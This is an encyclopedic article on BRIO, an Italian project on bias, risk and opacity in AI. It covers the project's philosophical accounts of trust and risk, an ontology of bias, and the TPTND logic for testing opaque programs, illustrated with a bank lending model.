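# BRIO: the Italian research project on bias, risk and opacity in AI

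## What the project set out to do, and who took part

BRIO, short for Bias, Risk and Opacity in AI, was an Italian research project on trustworthy artificial intelligence. Its members asked what would make an AI system deserve the trust of the people it affects, and how designers could build and check such a system. The project ran from June 2022 to May 2025 with funding from the Italian Ministry of University and Research (MUR). Giuseppe Primiero, a professor of logic at the University of Milan, directed it, and philosophers, logicians and computer scientists from five institutions took part. They produced papers in their own disciplines and the BRIO tool, a program that tests a model's outputs for unequal treatment of groups.

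### The problem and its terms

Roberta Ferrario and Daniele Porello, two project members, explained its purpose in The Reasoner (2022), a gazette about research on reasoning. Their examples of AI systems were automatic credit scoring, automated driving and recommender systems that support healthcare. Such systems make important decisions, and their developers often cannot guarantee how the systems will behave.

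It is hard to ensure that a modern AI system meets its specification, a precise statement of what a program must do. BRIO's page about the software lists this among the most challenging aspects of such systems, which "do not guarantee specification correctness" and may also lack a general formal description of their behaviour. A programmer who writes payroll software turns the tax rules into code and can check the code against the rules. In machine learning, a training procedure instead adjusts a model's internal numbers until its outputs fit a set of past cases. This produces a working model but no written rule that anyone could compare with the original intention.

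A bank's lending model illustrates the difficulty, and BRIO used nearly the same example to introduce its software. The bank has a database of past borrowers that includes their age, gender and level of education. It trains a model on these records to predict which new applicants will default (fail to repay), and rejects them.

Bias, in this setting, is a systematic distortion in how the model treats some group of people. Ferrario and Porello trace it to the way people collect and classify the training data. If the bank's records include few young borrowers, or if clerks recorded late payments more strictly for young borrowers than for older ones, the model may predict default for young applicants more often than their conduct warrants. Age is then a sensitive feature, meaning an attribute on which the decision should not improperly depend. A gap between age groups does not by itself prove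 bias, because young borrowers might really default more often. Somebody therefore has to decide what an acceptable model would look like before any test can begin.

*BRIO*, the project page of one partner, Politecnico di Milano, starts from the classical definition of risk as the probability of an adverse event combined with its consequences over a given period. For the bank's loan applicants, the adverse event is a wrongful refusal, and the consequence might be a house not bought or a business not opened. This differs from what bankers call "credit risk", the chance that a borrower does not repay. The Politecnico researchers doubted that anyone could reliably estimate the probability of most harms from AI, since some emerge only once people start using a system.

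A system is opaque when the people who rely on it cannot inspect or understand its inner workings. If a refused loan applicant asks why, the loan officer can show a score but cannot give a reason. Opacity also makes bias and risk worse because it makes them harder to assess. An auditor who cannot see how the model uses age has to infer it from the pattern of refusals, and a risk analyst cannot use the model's inner workings to estimate how often it will fail.

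Trustworthy AI is the European policy term for systems free enough of such defects to be relied on. *Paving the way for AI we can trust*, from the European Union's research information service CORDIS, gives the usual short definition, AI that is "ethical, lawful and robust". The term goes back to the ethics guidelines that an EU expert group issued in 2019, and BRIO used it in its full title, which includes the words "design, verification and development of Trustworthy AI".

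Ferrario and Porello acknowledged that by 2022 researchers had already studied these threats at length and that tools such as FairML, a program for auditing predictive models, were under development. But they found that the field lacked a way to apply this knowledge at the design stage, before a system is in use. According to *BIAS, RISK, OPACITY in AI*, the University of Milan's official record of the project, AI designers still struggled to base technical implementations on conceptual knowledge. BRIO planned to begin with philosophical principles, turn them into formal design procedures, and end with working code.

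### Money, dates and units

The grant came from PRIN, the ministry's scheme for research projects of significant national interest. According to guidance from the University of Siena, the 2020 call was open to three-year projects costing up to €1.2 million, with one to five units from different institutions. BRIO, project number 2020SSKZ7R, had five units, the maximum, but asked for much less than the maximum sum. The funding table, MUR's *Allegato B* (2021), lists an approved cost of €744,066, of which the ministry contributed €658,013. That contribution averages about €44,000 per unit per year. In line with this budget, BRIO advertised six postdoctoral posts on its site, two in logic at the University of Milan and one at each of the other institutions.

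The ministry placed BRIO in panel SH4, which covers the study of the human mind and also funded linguists and psychologists. BRIO was therefore funded as a humanities project, though one of its units was in an engineering department and it planned to eventually produce software.

The 36-month project formally began on 1 June 2022, but its members had already held a launch meeting on 3 February. According to the announcement in BRIO (2022), each unit presented its current research and how it connected with the rest.

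| Unit | Leading researchers | Main responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| University of Milan, Department of Philosophy | Giuseppe Primiero | Direction of the project; logic and verification |
| Politecnico di Milano, META research group | Viola Schiaffonati, Daniele Chiffi | Philosophical analysis of trust and risk |
| National Research Council (CNR), Laboratory for Applied Ontology, Trento | Roberta Ferrario | Formal ontology of bias and risk |
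| University of Genoa, Department of Antiquity, Philosophy and History | Daniele Porello | Formal ontology, together with the CNR |
| University of Naples Federico II, Department of Electrical Engineering and Information Technology | Roberto Prevete | Methods for explaining machine-learning models |

Although the units divided the work, those from Milan, CNR and Genoa met at the outset to prepare the ontology and the logical systems together (BRIO 2022).

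### The four objectives

Objective 1 was an epistemological and normative analysis of trustworthy AI, covering both what evidence entitles a bank to rely on its model's predictions and what the bank may then do with them. According to the University of Milan, the analysis was to cover the social acceptance of AI systems as well as their reliability. It was also to examine the requirement of meaningful human control, which means that people keep real authority over what an autonomous system does. A loan officer who approves every recommendation unread may formally meet such a requirement but has no real control over the decisions. Schiaffonati and Chiffi led this part. According to their page at the Politecnico di Milano, they thought philosophy could help in practice because technical fixes and ethical guidelines both have limits. Technical fixes fall short because engineers cannot model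 every important aspect of risk in advance, and ethical guidelines are so abstract that they sometimes offer no concrete help with a specific problem.

The plan for Objective 2 was to build a formal ontology, a description, readable by both people and machines, of the kinds of things in a domain and how they relate. Ferrario and Porello explained in The Reasoner how to build one. The modeller first collects definitions from fields such as cognitive science, epistemology and law, and ideally interviews experts. The modeller then draws up a taxonomy of the main notions and finally writes axioms, which are constraints on how the notions relate, in a formal language such as OWL, the Web Ontology Language. BRIO's ontology was to cover the types of bias in the literature and the risks of building or using a biased system. The group planned to extend existing ontologies of trust and risk based on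 DOLCE and UFO, two general-purpose frameworks for categories such as object, event and quality.

The researchers justified doing so much conceptual work by arguing that AI systems contain hidden assumptions. In the bank's model, "default" might mean one missed payment or a loan written off, and anyone reading the prediction needs to know which. Once the assumptions are explicit, users can at least understand what the system is supposed to do, and designers can identify which biases and risks might affect it.

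Objective 3 moved the project from describing these notions to reasoning with them. The researchers planned formal models of safe AI and tools for verification, which means using logic to check whether a system meets a stated requirement. They proposed two approaches. The first was to extend description logics, the family of formal languages that underlies OWL, to represent opacity, bias and risk. The second was to develop proof systems and semantics for trust under uncertainty, which would specify exactly when someone could derive a statement such as "this program's outputs are trustworthy". The best-known product of this work is TPTND, the Milan group's logic for comparing a program's observed output frequencies with the ones it should have.

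Objective 4 addressed opacity through a computational framework for explaining machine-learning models. Its distinctive idea was to base explanations on middle-level features, which lie between a model's raw input and its final output. For an image classifier, highlighting the parts of the pictured object that led to a decision is closer to how people give reasons than highlighting single pixels, from which a person learns little. The framework was to use the way such parts form hierarchies and combine into larger wholes. The Naples unit specialised in explainable AI, and its postdoctoral post was in that field.

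The philosophical analysis was meant to guide the ontology, which would in turn feed into the logic. The published work was more loosely connected. BRIO's publication list includes papers on forecasting blood glucose in type 1 diabetes, brain signals, Frege's logic and uncertainty in city planning, alongside those on bias and trust. The units evidently continued their own research while contributing to the shared project, which is unsurprising given how little money each of them had.

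### Workshops, final meeting and software

The project's main public forum was BEWARE, a workshop on bias, ethical AI, explainability and logic held alongside the annual conference of the Italian Association for Artificial Intelligence. The organisers of three separate events, one of them BRIO's own, merged them to create the workshop, which first met in Udine on 2 December 2022. BEWARE (2022) argued in its call for papers that logical rules suit the field because people can easily understand them and they are well suited to representing causes, but that they need support from conceptual taxonomies and socio-economic analysis.

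The workshop's second edition took place in Rome on 6 November 2023. The *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Bias, Ethical AI, Explainability*, edited by Guido Boella, Fabio Aurelio D'Asaro and colleagues, record 11 submissions and 9 acceptances. The workshop served more to let a small community exchange work than to select papers strictly. This is relevant to the BRIO tool because the paper that introduced the software appeared in this volume. D'Asaro and Primiero co-wrote that paper and were also among the volume's editors. A third edition followed in Bolzano on 26 November 2024, and Coraglia, D'Asaro and colleagues (2024) published its proceedings as *BEWARE 2024*. The series continued after the grant ended, and BEWARE (2026) announced a fourth edition for Perugia in October 2026.

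Members took turns writing a column in *The Reasoner* for readers outside the workshops. Primiero opened it in January 2022. By 2025, twelve more instalments had appeared, and all five units had contributed.

BRIO held its closing conference at the University of Milan on 1 and 2 July 2025, a month after the funding period ended. Topics in the published programme range from proof theory for fairness to the misgendering of people by software that guesses gender. The second afternoon was an industrial track, with speakers from the bank Intesa Sanpaolo, the consultancy Deloitte, the company Kube, whose talk was titled "The Cost of Fairness", and CRIF, a credit-information company in Bologna.

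BRIO's industrial partner was Alkemy, a Milan consultancy, which took part through the data scientist Davide Posillipo. Alkemy's deep-learning team and the BRIO researchers built the first version of the BRIO tool and released it as open-source software called BRIOxAlkemy. They meant it for developers and data scientists to test their own models.

Development then passed to MIRAI, a spin-off of the University of Milan's philosophy department. Primiero co-founded the company and is its Chief Research Officer. The abstract for *BRIO*, a talk Primiero gave about the tool in July 2025, credited the tool's development to MIRAI and did not mention Alkemy. MIRAI also helped organise the industrial track at the closing conference.

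The people who built the software have also evaluated it. *Evaluating AI fairness in credit scoring* (Coraglia, Genco and colleagues, 2024) applies the tool to lending data. Three of its seven authors, Greta Coraglia, Francesco Genco and Posillipo, list MIRAI among their affiliations, and Primiero is a fourth author. All four also co-wrote the paper that introduced the tool. Two other authors work for CRIF, a credit information company. The paper lists these affiliations openly, and they do not make the findings wrong. But the evaluation was not independent, because most of the authors had a professional or commercial interest in the tool's success.

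## Philosophical arguments about trust, risk and bias

### Can an AI system be trustworthy?

BRIO took the phrase "trustworthy AI" from European policy, and some philosophers think the phrase makes no sense. One of them, Thomas Metzinger, belonged to the expert group that wrote the EU's 2019 ethics guidelines, but he called the idea "conceptual nonsense", arguing that only people can be trustworthy or untrustworthy.

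The objection depends on a distinction between trust and reliance. Relying on something means acting on the supposition that it will do what one expects, as people do with seat belts and laptop batteries. Trusting a person takes reliance plus something more, and philosophers disagree about what. One influential answer is an expectation of goodwill. A patient who trusts a surgeon expects the surgeon to mean well, as well as to operate well. Other accounts refer to the trusted person's interests or moral obligations. On any of these views, the argument goes, an entity is trustworthy only if it has the right motives or meets its obligations. AI systems have no motives or obligations, so they can be neither trustworthy nor untrustworthy. Some critics therefore prefer the term "reliable AI".

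Other philosophers avoid the problem by treating trust as a rational expectation about performance. On one such account, a doctor trusts a diagnostic system once the doctor stops checking on it. A machine can earn this kind of trust, but it is hard to see how such trust differs from reliance.

Giacomo Zanotti, Mattia Petrolo, Daniele Chiffi and Viola Schiaffonati rejected both positions in *Keep trusting!* (2023), which BRIO lists among its journal articles. They began by asking what purpose the concept of trustworthy AI serves. The 2019 guidelines turn four principles (respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability) into seven practical requirements. Only one of these, technical robustness and safety, covers accuracy and resistance to attack. The rest include human oversight, privacy, non-discrimination and accountability. They concluded that the term "trustworthy"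 is useful because it covers what "reliable" leaves out. Their main example was software that detects skin cancer. Some of these systems match specialists in tests, but some perform much worse on dark skin.

They then proposed that trust in people and trust in AI are two notions with a common core. Both require reliability and something more, and both give a vulnerable person some assurance when the outcome is uncertain. In their example, someone climbs a rickety ladder while a colleague, Jessie, holds it. The climber might still fall, but Jessie has a moral obligation not to let go on purpose. With an AI system, the comparable assurance comes from the values and ethical constraints that its designers build in. A machine can be fair or transparent without having motives, so the argument from missing motives no longer applies. They did not extend this notion of trust to lifts and thermostats,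 because AI systems act more independently, are harder to understand and increasingly make high-stakes decisions.

*Two Dogmas of Trustworthy AI* (2024), by the same four authors, traces the objection to two unwarranted assumptions, one about how trustworthy AI relates to trust between people and the other about whether people mean "trust" literally when they apply it to AI. The paper argues that giving up either assumption answers the objection. Someone who finds the two-notion theory unconvincing could therefore still use the term, provided they do not take it literally.

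These replies defeat the charge of nonsense, since anyone may give a word a second sense if they explain it. It is less clear whether the second sense deserves the name "trust". In the ladder example, Jessie owes the climber something and would be to blame for letting go, whereas a bank's lending model owes an applicant nothing. If the model is fair, the bank's staff made it fair and keep it that way. An applicant with a complaint would have to hold them to account, so the assurance seems to come from the people behind the system.

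The paper addresses the worry that its vocabulary might shift responsibility away from humans. It replies that adding ethical demands to the notion of reliability would carry the same danger, because designers might then treat moral questions as engineering constraints. This reply shows that the rival vocabulary is no safer, but it does not resolve the original worry.

Angel (2026) argues in *The Legal Life of Trust* that in privacy law and the governance of online platforms, the trusted party was an organisation, which had a legal identity and could have duties. Talk of trustworthy AI shifts trust to the system itself, and audits and benchmarks then examine the system's performance instead of the company's conduct. In Angel's view, this treats vulnerability as only the risk of technical error, although it also includes exposure to monopoly and political manipulation. The criticism applies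 only partly to the BRIO account, since the requirements it builds on include accountability. But the account does not specify who must answer to whom. Ben Wagner of TU Delft came closer to doing so at a BRIO meeting. According to Zanotti (2025), in *Fourth BRIO Meeting & Idea League Ethics*, he argued that accountability needs several interlocking mechanisms, including audits, transparency databases and corporate reporting.

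Zanotti later became more sceptical about trust. The programme of BRIO's closing conference lists a talk by Zanotti called "Distrusting Trust in AI", and in the same year Zanotti published *AI systems should be trustworthy, not trusted* in the journal AI & Society. In the abstract, Zanotti argues that developers should not aim to win people's trust, because trust depends on contextual and non-rational influences that may have little to do with how trustworthy a system is. For example, a loan applicant might trust a model because the bank's website looks professional.

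This revises the 2023 position. Zanotti still defends trustworthiness as a standard for systems, but no longer treats producing trust as the goal. Psychological research partly supports this change. *Healthy distrust in AI systems* (2025) cites recent studies that suggest a person can trust and distrust the same system at once, and this may be typical of people who understand its limits well. A developer who tried to remove all distrust might therefore also remove some good judgement.

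### Hazard, exposure and vulnerability

The Politecnico group held that trust has a role only where someone is vulnerable to harm, and developed a separate account of risk. Under the classical definition, risk is the probability of harm multiplied by the size of the damage. If a lending model wrongly refuses one applicant in 100, and each wrongful refusal costs the applicant €20,000, the expected damage is €200 per applicant. The expected damage is the same for a model that wrongly refuses one in ten at a cost of €2,000 each. The figure is useful for comparison, but it does not show who bears the harm or what the bank could change.

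In *AI-Related Risk*, Zanotti, Chiffi and Schiaffonati (2024) borrowed a more detailed analysis from research on natural disasters, which divides risk into hazard, exposure and vulnerability. They used an earthquake as an example in a companion paper, *AI-related Risk and Uncertainty* (2024). The hazard, or source of potential harm, is the earthquake itself, and assessing it means estimating its probability and magnitude. Exposure covers the people and property in the area. Vulnerability is how easily the earthquake would harm them, which depends on factors such as building standards and evacuation plans. A government can't prevent an earthquake, but it can reduce exposure by restricting building near a fault and reduce vulnerability by strengthening the houses already there.

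In the bank's case, the hazard is a wrongful refusal by the model. Assessing this hazard includes estimating how often the model makes this mistake and how large the loan is. The bank can reduce the hazard by correcting its records, retraining the model or withdrawing it. (In the BRIO tool, "hazard value" instead means a score for fairness violations.) Exposure consists of the applicants whom the model assesses. A trial at one branch exposes a few hundred people, while a product sold to every bank in the country exposes millions. The bank can reduce exposure by using the model only for small loans.

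Vulnerability depends on the applicant's circumstances. A rejected applicant with savings and three other lenders to try will lose a week, while one who needs the loan to keep a business open and has already been turned away by every other lender may lose the business. A quick appeal to a loan officer with authority to reverse the decision would reduce this vulnerability, even if the model stayed the same. Two banks using the same model could therefore create very different risks, and an engineer who examined only the model would miss the difference.

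The companion paper gives examples in which one component of risk dominates. A fault in an AI system that manages road traffic can kill people, so the hazard is high. A recommender system on a very large online platform (in EU law, one with more than 45 million monthly users in the Union) may do little harm to each person but reaches a great many people. Care robots for elderly people call for caution mainly because their users are vulnerable.

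The approach was not entirely new to AI research. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) includes the equation Risk = Hazard × Exposure × Vulnerability, with a note that the multiplication sign merely indicates interaction. The Politecnico group's scheme needs the same qualification. The group holds that a high hazard can be enough to make a system high-risk whatever its exposure and vulnerability, but literal multiplication would give zero risk if nobody was exposed. The scheme sorts the reasons for concern and the possible remedies but does not produce a score. Assessing the hazard still involves probability.

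Risk is hardest to assess for general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots. To estimate the hazard, a developer must list the ways a model could fail or be misused, but people can use these models for tasks no one designed them for. Many are also free and open to the public, so it is difficult to say who is exposed. Nobody can assess vulnerability without knowing the uses or the users. Zanotti and colleagues call this severe uncertainty and contrast it with a game of dice, in which a player knows every outcome and its probability. For example, anyone could foresee that people would get a code-writing model to produce malware, but it was unclear how to assign a probability to this before the model's release.

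When knowledge is imprecise, analysts can, for example, give a range of probabilities instead of a single figure. The group argues that for some uses of AI even a range would have no sound basis, because the systems are complex and opaque, and most run on proprietary software, which makes their malfunctions harder to predict. The group adds that the systems are new, so there is little data on their use, and that they can be put to many different tasks. The shortage of data eases as records of real use accumulate, and the public has had access to such chatbots since November 2022. The systems' flexibility will remain a problem, since people can keep finding new uses for the same model.

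The two papers are in some tension. In *AI-Related Risk*, the group recommended their three-part analysis as particularly useful for general-purpose systems, but in the companion paper they showed that all three parts are hard to estimate for those systems. The claims are compatible if the analysis serves mainly to guide precautions. For example, a company can reduce exposure by limiting a model's first release to a small group of users, even if it doesn't know the probability of any particular failure.

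The group planned to study how several risks interact and trigger one another, and Zanotti and others presented work on this at the closing conference. Schiaffonati (2026) still presented the three-part analysis in *AI-related Risks*, a lecture at TU Wien a year after the grant ended.

### What the analysis means for the AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sorts AI systems into four tiers: unacceptable, high, limited and minimal risk. The Act bans practices in the top tier and places the heaviest duties on high-risk systems. Annex III lists many of these by use, including the assessment of people's creditworthiness, so it covers the bank's model. The idea of matching rules to risk goes back to the expert group's 2019 guidelines. *A Social Disruptiveness-Based Approach to AI Governance* quotes the group's statement that risks "must be handled appropriately and proportionately".

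Article 3 of the Act uses the classical definition of risk, the probability of harm combined with its severity. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) quotes almost the same definition from ISO/IEC Guide 51, on which many international product-safety standards are based.

The Politecnico group pointed out that the definition is not the only one available, particularly for people who design measures to reduce risk, but did not call it wrong. A tier shows how risky a system is but not where the risk comes from. A traffic controller and a care robot may both count as high-risk, although the first mainly needs technical safeguards and the second mainly needs protection for its users. The group also objected that a definition based on probability fits poorly where nobody can estimate the probability.

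In a harsher legal analysis, Ebers (2024) argued that some of the Act's main provisions are not truly based on risk, because lawmakers relied little on empirical evidence, did not weigh risks against benefits and did not provide for case-by-case classification. In Ebers's view, the Act therefore regulates some areas too much and others too little. The three-part analysis helps explain the complaint about classification. If exposure and vulnerability vary from one bank to another, a list of uses cannot capture the risk of each deployment.

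The EU AI Act takes some account of these differences. Recital 110, on general-purpose models, treats systemic risk as increasing with a model's capabilities and reach, and reach is close to what disaster researchers call exposure. Even so, *Complex systems perspective in assessing risks in artificial intelligence* finds systemic risk underdefined in the Act. It also notes that the harms develop over very different periods, since an injury to one person's health may appear within weeks while damage to democracy may take decades.

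BRIO's work has no documented effect on the Act or on any technical standard. The European Parliament had already approved the text when the group wrote its paper on uncertainty, so the paper could at most have influenced how people apply the law. The group suggested only that its analysis might provide a theoretical basis for risk assessment. BRIO's publication list contains no submissions to lawmakers or contributions to standards.

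### Bias as a fault in an inference

Roberta Ferrario and Daniele Porello asked what kind of thing can be biased. Earlier ontologies catalogued biases and suggested ways to measure them, but left the notion of bias unanalysed. Ferrario, Porello and colleagues analysed it in *Taming the Sea of Errors* (2025) using DOLCE, the general-purpose ontology that the project had planned to extend. DOLCE divides everything into objects, which persist through time; events, which unfold over time; qualities, such as an object's weight; and abstract entities, such as numbers. It also covers the concepts that people use to classify things, and the group classified the kinds of bias as concepts of this sort.

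On their account, these concepts classify inferences, which are claims that a person or machine asserts on the basis of other claims. For instance, the bank's model predicts from the records of past borrowers that a new applicant will default. This definition suits opaque systems because an auditor can observe the conclusion without seeing the computation. An inference involves an agent that draws it, the objects it is about, the concepts it uses and the time it takes place. Identifying a bias means saying which of these elements was badly chosen.

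Something can be "badly chosen" only by some standard. The group distinguishes statistical standards, such as how well a sample represents a population, from social ones, which may be ethical or legal. An inference can meet one standard and violate the other. The group cites COMPAS, software that US courts have used to estimate whether defendants will reoffend, as a case in which a statistically correct inference may still be biased on ethical grounds. It uses these distinctions to separate four kinds of bias, which the loan example can illustrate.

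| Kind of bias | What is at fault | Example in the bank's model |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | The choice of past observations | The records contain very few young borrowers |
| Specification | The features or labels that describe the data | Clerks record a single late payment as "default" |
| Inductive | The way the agent generalises from the data | The chosen algorithm fits large groups well and small ones badly |
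| Deployment | The match between training and use | The bank trains the model on city customers and uses it in farming regions |

A deviation from a standard is not necessarily bad. Hiring quotas deliberately introduce one bias to correct another, and the group wanted an ontology that could represent this without classifying it as good or bad. Similarly, a bank may remove age from its data to respect a social norm, even if age is statistically relevant.

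The ontology gives auditors a common vocabulary and a list of possible sources of bias to check, but it does not detect bias by itself. Either too few young borrowers in the data or an ill-suited algorithm could produce the same pattern of refusals, and an auditor could not tell which was responsible from the refusals alone. Users also still have to choose the standard themselves. The paper describes the ontology as preliminary, and BRIO lists the extension of DOLCE among its software.

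### Labels that go out of date

Time is one of the elements of an inference in this ontology. *Data Quality Dimensions for Fair AI* (Quaresmini and Primiero, 2023) examined how a correct label can become wrong over time. Its case was misgendering by automatic gender recognition, software that assigns a gender to a photograph of a face. Quaresmini and Primiero opposed automatic gender recognition but noted that it was already a standard feature of commercial systems, and asked how to make its errors less unfair.

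They tested their ideas against the method behind Cleanlab, a tool that finds wrong labels in a dataset. A model first gives each image a probability for each label. Cleanlab then sets a threshold for each label, equal to the average probability the model gives that label across the images carrying it. If an image labelled "cat" has a tiger probability above the tiger threshold, Cleanlab counts it as a likely tiger. It uses the counts for all pairs of labels to estimate p(ỹ = i | y* = j), the probability that an item whose true label is j carries the label i in the data.

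This works well for cats and tigers because each animal has one true label, which is on the list and never changes. Quaresmini and Primiero describe two cases in which those assumptions fail. When the only labels are "male" and "female", a non-binary person has no correct label. This is a problem of completeness, meaning whether the data and labels have enough scope for the task, and adding a category may correct it. A transgender person's label may be right at one time and wrong at another. Adding categories does not solve this problem, which is one of timeliness, meaning whether the data are up to date enough for the task.

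The proposed remedy is to attach a time to each label. It replaces Cleanlab's fixed probability with the probability that label i is wrong at time tₙ, given that label j was correct m steps earlier. Confidence in a label falls as time passes, and after a set interval someone must check both the data and the list of labels again. The same reasoning applies to less personal records. A bank's 2022 record of a borrower as employed may have been accurate then but wrong when the borrower applies for a loan in 2026.

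The proposal is theoretical, and Quaresmini and Primiero presented it as preparation for later software, possibly within the BRIO tool. It needs an estimate of how often labels change, which they do not derive from real data. Even a good estimate for a population would not show whether a particular person's label had changed, and the operator could learn that more easily by asking. The model also represents a transgender person's gender as changing from one label to another. Some people would say instead that the earlier label was always wrong, and in their view a date on the label would misdescribe the error. Quaresmini continued the work with Zanotti, and they presented a further strategy against misgendering at the closing conference.

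### Meaningful human control

The philosopher Guglielmo Tamburrini worked on meaningful human control in two fields where errors can kill. BRIO's publication list includes his 2024 chapter with Fanny Ficuciello and M. H. Hamedani on increasingly autonomous surgical robots, and a 2025 chapter on AI-powered warfare. The project's account of trust left open who should answer for what a system does, and meaningful human control requires that some person be in a position to do so. The difficulty depends on the setting. A surgeon attends to one patient and may be able to stop the robot, but a military commander may receive proposed targets faster than anyone can check them.

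## Logics for checking opaque programs, and methods for explaining them

A loan officer who is supposed to keep control of a lending model has to know whether it works as it should. If the model is opaque, nobody can find this out by reading its code. The logicians in Milan proposed running such a program many times and comparing the results with what a sound program would produce, much as one would toss a coin repeatedly to check whether it is fair. The Naples unit instead tried to explain why a model gave a particular output.

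### The trust rule

In *Checking trustworthiness of probabilistic computations in a typed natural deduction system* (2022), D'Asaro, Genco and Primiero turned the coin test into a logic called Trustworthy Probabilistic Typed Natural Deduction (TPTND). Natural deduction is a style of formal proof with two sets of rules for each logical notion, one for introducing it and one for drawing consequences from it. In TPTND, a type is a label for a kind of output, such as heads or tails.

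The basic statement of the logic is the judgement `Γ ⊢ φ`, which means that φ holds under the assumptions Γ. These assumptions describe a probability distribution. φ usually takes one of three forms, in which an underscore marks a subscript.

| Form of φ | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `x : α_a` | The random variable x has the value α with theoretical probability a |
| `t_n : α_ã` | The expected probability of the output α in n runs of the process t is a |
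| `t_n : α_f` | The output α appeared with frequency f in n runs of the process t |

For example, `Γ ⊢ toss_100 : Heads_30/100` records that 100 tosses gave 30 heads. The rule for introducing trust, labelled IT, compares a theoretical probability with an observed frequency:

```
Γ ⊢ x : α_a     Δ ⊢ u_n : α_f     |a − f| ≤ ε(n)
------------------------------------------------  IT
            Γ, Δ ⊢ Trust(u_n : α_f)
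```

The conclusion below the line follows from the three premises above it. Γ is the distribution the program ought to follow, and Δ is the one it actually runs under. Δ may be completely unknown, which is how the logic can handle opaque programs. The threshold ε(n) depends on the number of runs. If a and f differ by more than ε(n), a matching rule, IUT, yields `UTrust(u_n : α_f)`, the denial of trust. Under a further rule, trust implies that the observed frequency is compatible with a true probability between a − ε(n) and a + ε(n).

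The logic leaves the threshold open. In the revised version, published in the *Journal of Logic and Computation* in 2025, D'Asaro, Genco and Primiero call it a design choice. Their examples use a 95% confidence interval, the range of probabilities that fit the observed data at that level of confidence.

Suppose a coin that should land heads half the time lands heads 62 times in 100 tosses. For a fair coin, the standard 95% threshold is about 0.98/√n, or 0.098 for 100 tosses. The observed frequency is off by 0.12, so the verdict is UTrust. The verdict would have been different halfway through, and it could change again later.

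| Tosses | Heads | Frequency | Gap from 0.5 | ε(n) | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 31 | 0.62 | 0.12 | 0.139 | Trust |
| 100 | 62 | 0.62 | 0.12 | 0.098 | UTrust |
| 400 | 212 | 0.53 | 0.03 | 0.049 | Trust |

The coin passes after 50 tosses because a gap of 0.12 could easily be due to chance in so short a series. "Trust" therefore means only that the runs so far have shown no significant discrepancy. D'Asaro and colleagues describe a similar reversal with a die. It fails after showing a five in 5 of its first 10 throws. The next 20 throws include only 3 fives, and the die passes on the combined total of 8 in 30.

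### What the theorems guarantee

A statistician could do the same test in one line, but D'Asaro and colleagues wanted a logic because it makes the assumptions explicit, has rules for combining results, and would let them prove general facts about such reasoning.

One theorem carries the strong law of large numbers over into the calculus. It states that as the number of runs grows, the frequency of an output approaches its true probability, with probability 1. Another, called subject reduction, ensures that the logic can derive any combination of results it can already derive. A third, called progress, states that, given enough runs, either the logic will derive trust in a process or the process is untrustworthy, but it doesn't specify how many runs are enough.

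D'Asaro and colleagues add that a larger sample can make a wrong verdict as unlikely as the auditor wants. This is true of the error of trusting a biased coin, but a fair coin will still fail about one test in 20, however many times it is tossed, unless the auditor also raises the confidence level above 95%.

The theorem on output preservation is meant to show that trust is preserved when processes are combined in certain ways. The 2022 version covered a rule for separating alternatives ("heads or tails"), which the journal version drops. The journal version still covers pairs of independent processes, but the theorem as stated is false for them. For example, two coins that should each land heads with probability 0.5 might show a frequency of 0.6, so each is off by 0.10. The logic multiplies the frequencies to get 0.36 for a pair of heads, against an expected 0.25, so the pair is off by 0.11.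 With a threshold of 0.105, both coins pass but the pair fails. The trust rule is unaffected, but an auditor who trusts two components must still test the combination.

### Where the expected probability comes from

Unlike a fair coin, a lending model has no agreed correct behaviour. It also normally gives the same applicant the same answer every time, so n runs require n different applicants. The auditor therefore has to choose both what frequency to expect and whom to sample.

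Suppose the model approves 120 of 200 applicants under 30, a frequency of 0.60. One auditor thinks the bank should approve young applicants at the same rate as older ones, which is 70%. The gap of 0.10 exceeds the 95% threshold of about 0.064, so the verdict is UTrust. Another auditor thinks the approval rate should match the repayment rate, which is 62% for young borrowers. The gap is then 0.02, so the verdict on the same approvals is Trust.

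Ceragioli and Primiero (2025), in *Trustworthiness Preservation by Copies of Machine Learning Systems*, mention the second kind of benchmark, the objective probability that a candidate repays, and add that it must be available. Often it isn't; a bank, for example, knows the repayment record only of people it lent to. If its records are also biased against young borrowers, the benchmark shares the bias of the model's training data, and the model will pass the check.

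The most realistic example in D'Asaro and colleagues, an imagined test of closed-source software that shortlists CVs, has the same weakness. When the auditor compares shortlists with the Italian population, one with 3 women out of 10 passes, but one with 7 out of 30 fails. If the reference population is 70% female, 3 out of 10 also fails. Either population may differ from the people who applied for the job.

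D'Asaro and colleagues describe the finished proof as a certificate. It shows that the verdict follows from the premises. It also records which expected distribution the auditor used, so that others can challenge the choice, but it cannot show that the choice was right.

Even with a well-chosen benchmark, the test compares only frequencies. A model that approved a random 62% of young applicants would pass the second auditor's test while refusing many reliable borrowers. The auditor could test narrower groups, such as young applicants with steady jobs and no debts, but each group would contain fewer people, so the threshold would widen. The method also doesn't explain why a particular applicant was refused.

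### Related logics

*A Typed λ-Calculus for Establishing Trust in Probabilistic Programs* (Genco and Primiero, 2023) builds the test into a programming language. A lambda-calculus is a minimal formal language in which every program is a function. This one has an operator that runs a program n times and collects the outputs. Another operator, `Trust?`, compares the outputs with a target distribution and returns True or False. The calculus can therefore carry out the kind of experiment that TPTND is used to reason about.

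The two systems can treat small samples in opposite ways. In TPTND, with the 95% threshold used above, a single toss always passes. In the lambda-calculus, the threshold doesn't change with the number of runs. After one toss the frequency of heads is either 0 or 1, so a fair coin misses its target by 0.5 and fails any reasonable threshold. Genco and Primiero therefore add a measure of confidence, based on the probability that a program passes as the number of runs increases. They prove that this measure tends to complete trust for programs that are properly defined with respect to the target. They left the formal representation of black-box programs for later work.

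In a 2024 article in the *International Journal of Approximate Reasoning*, Ekaterina Kubyshkina and Primiero gave TPTND a semantics, an account of what makes its statements true. It uses possible worlds, the different ways a computation might turn out. One model represents the theoretical probabilities and another represents the frequencies found in tests. A process is trustworthy if the two agree within set limits. Logicians can check TPTND's formal rules against this independent account of their meaning.

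Mattia Petrolo, Kubyshkina and Primiero studied opacity itself in a paper for the 2023 BEWARE workshop. Their logic describes a person's knowledge of an algorithm, or their evidence about it. In this logic, opacity depends on the person as well as the system, so a lending model may be more opaque to the loan officer than to the engineer who trained it.

### Copies of a trusted model

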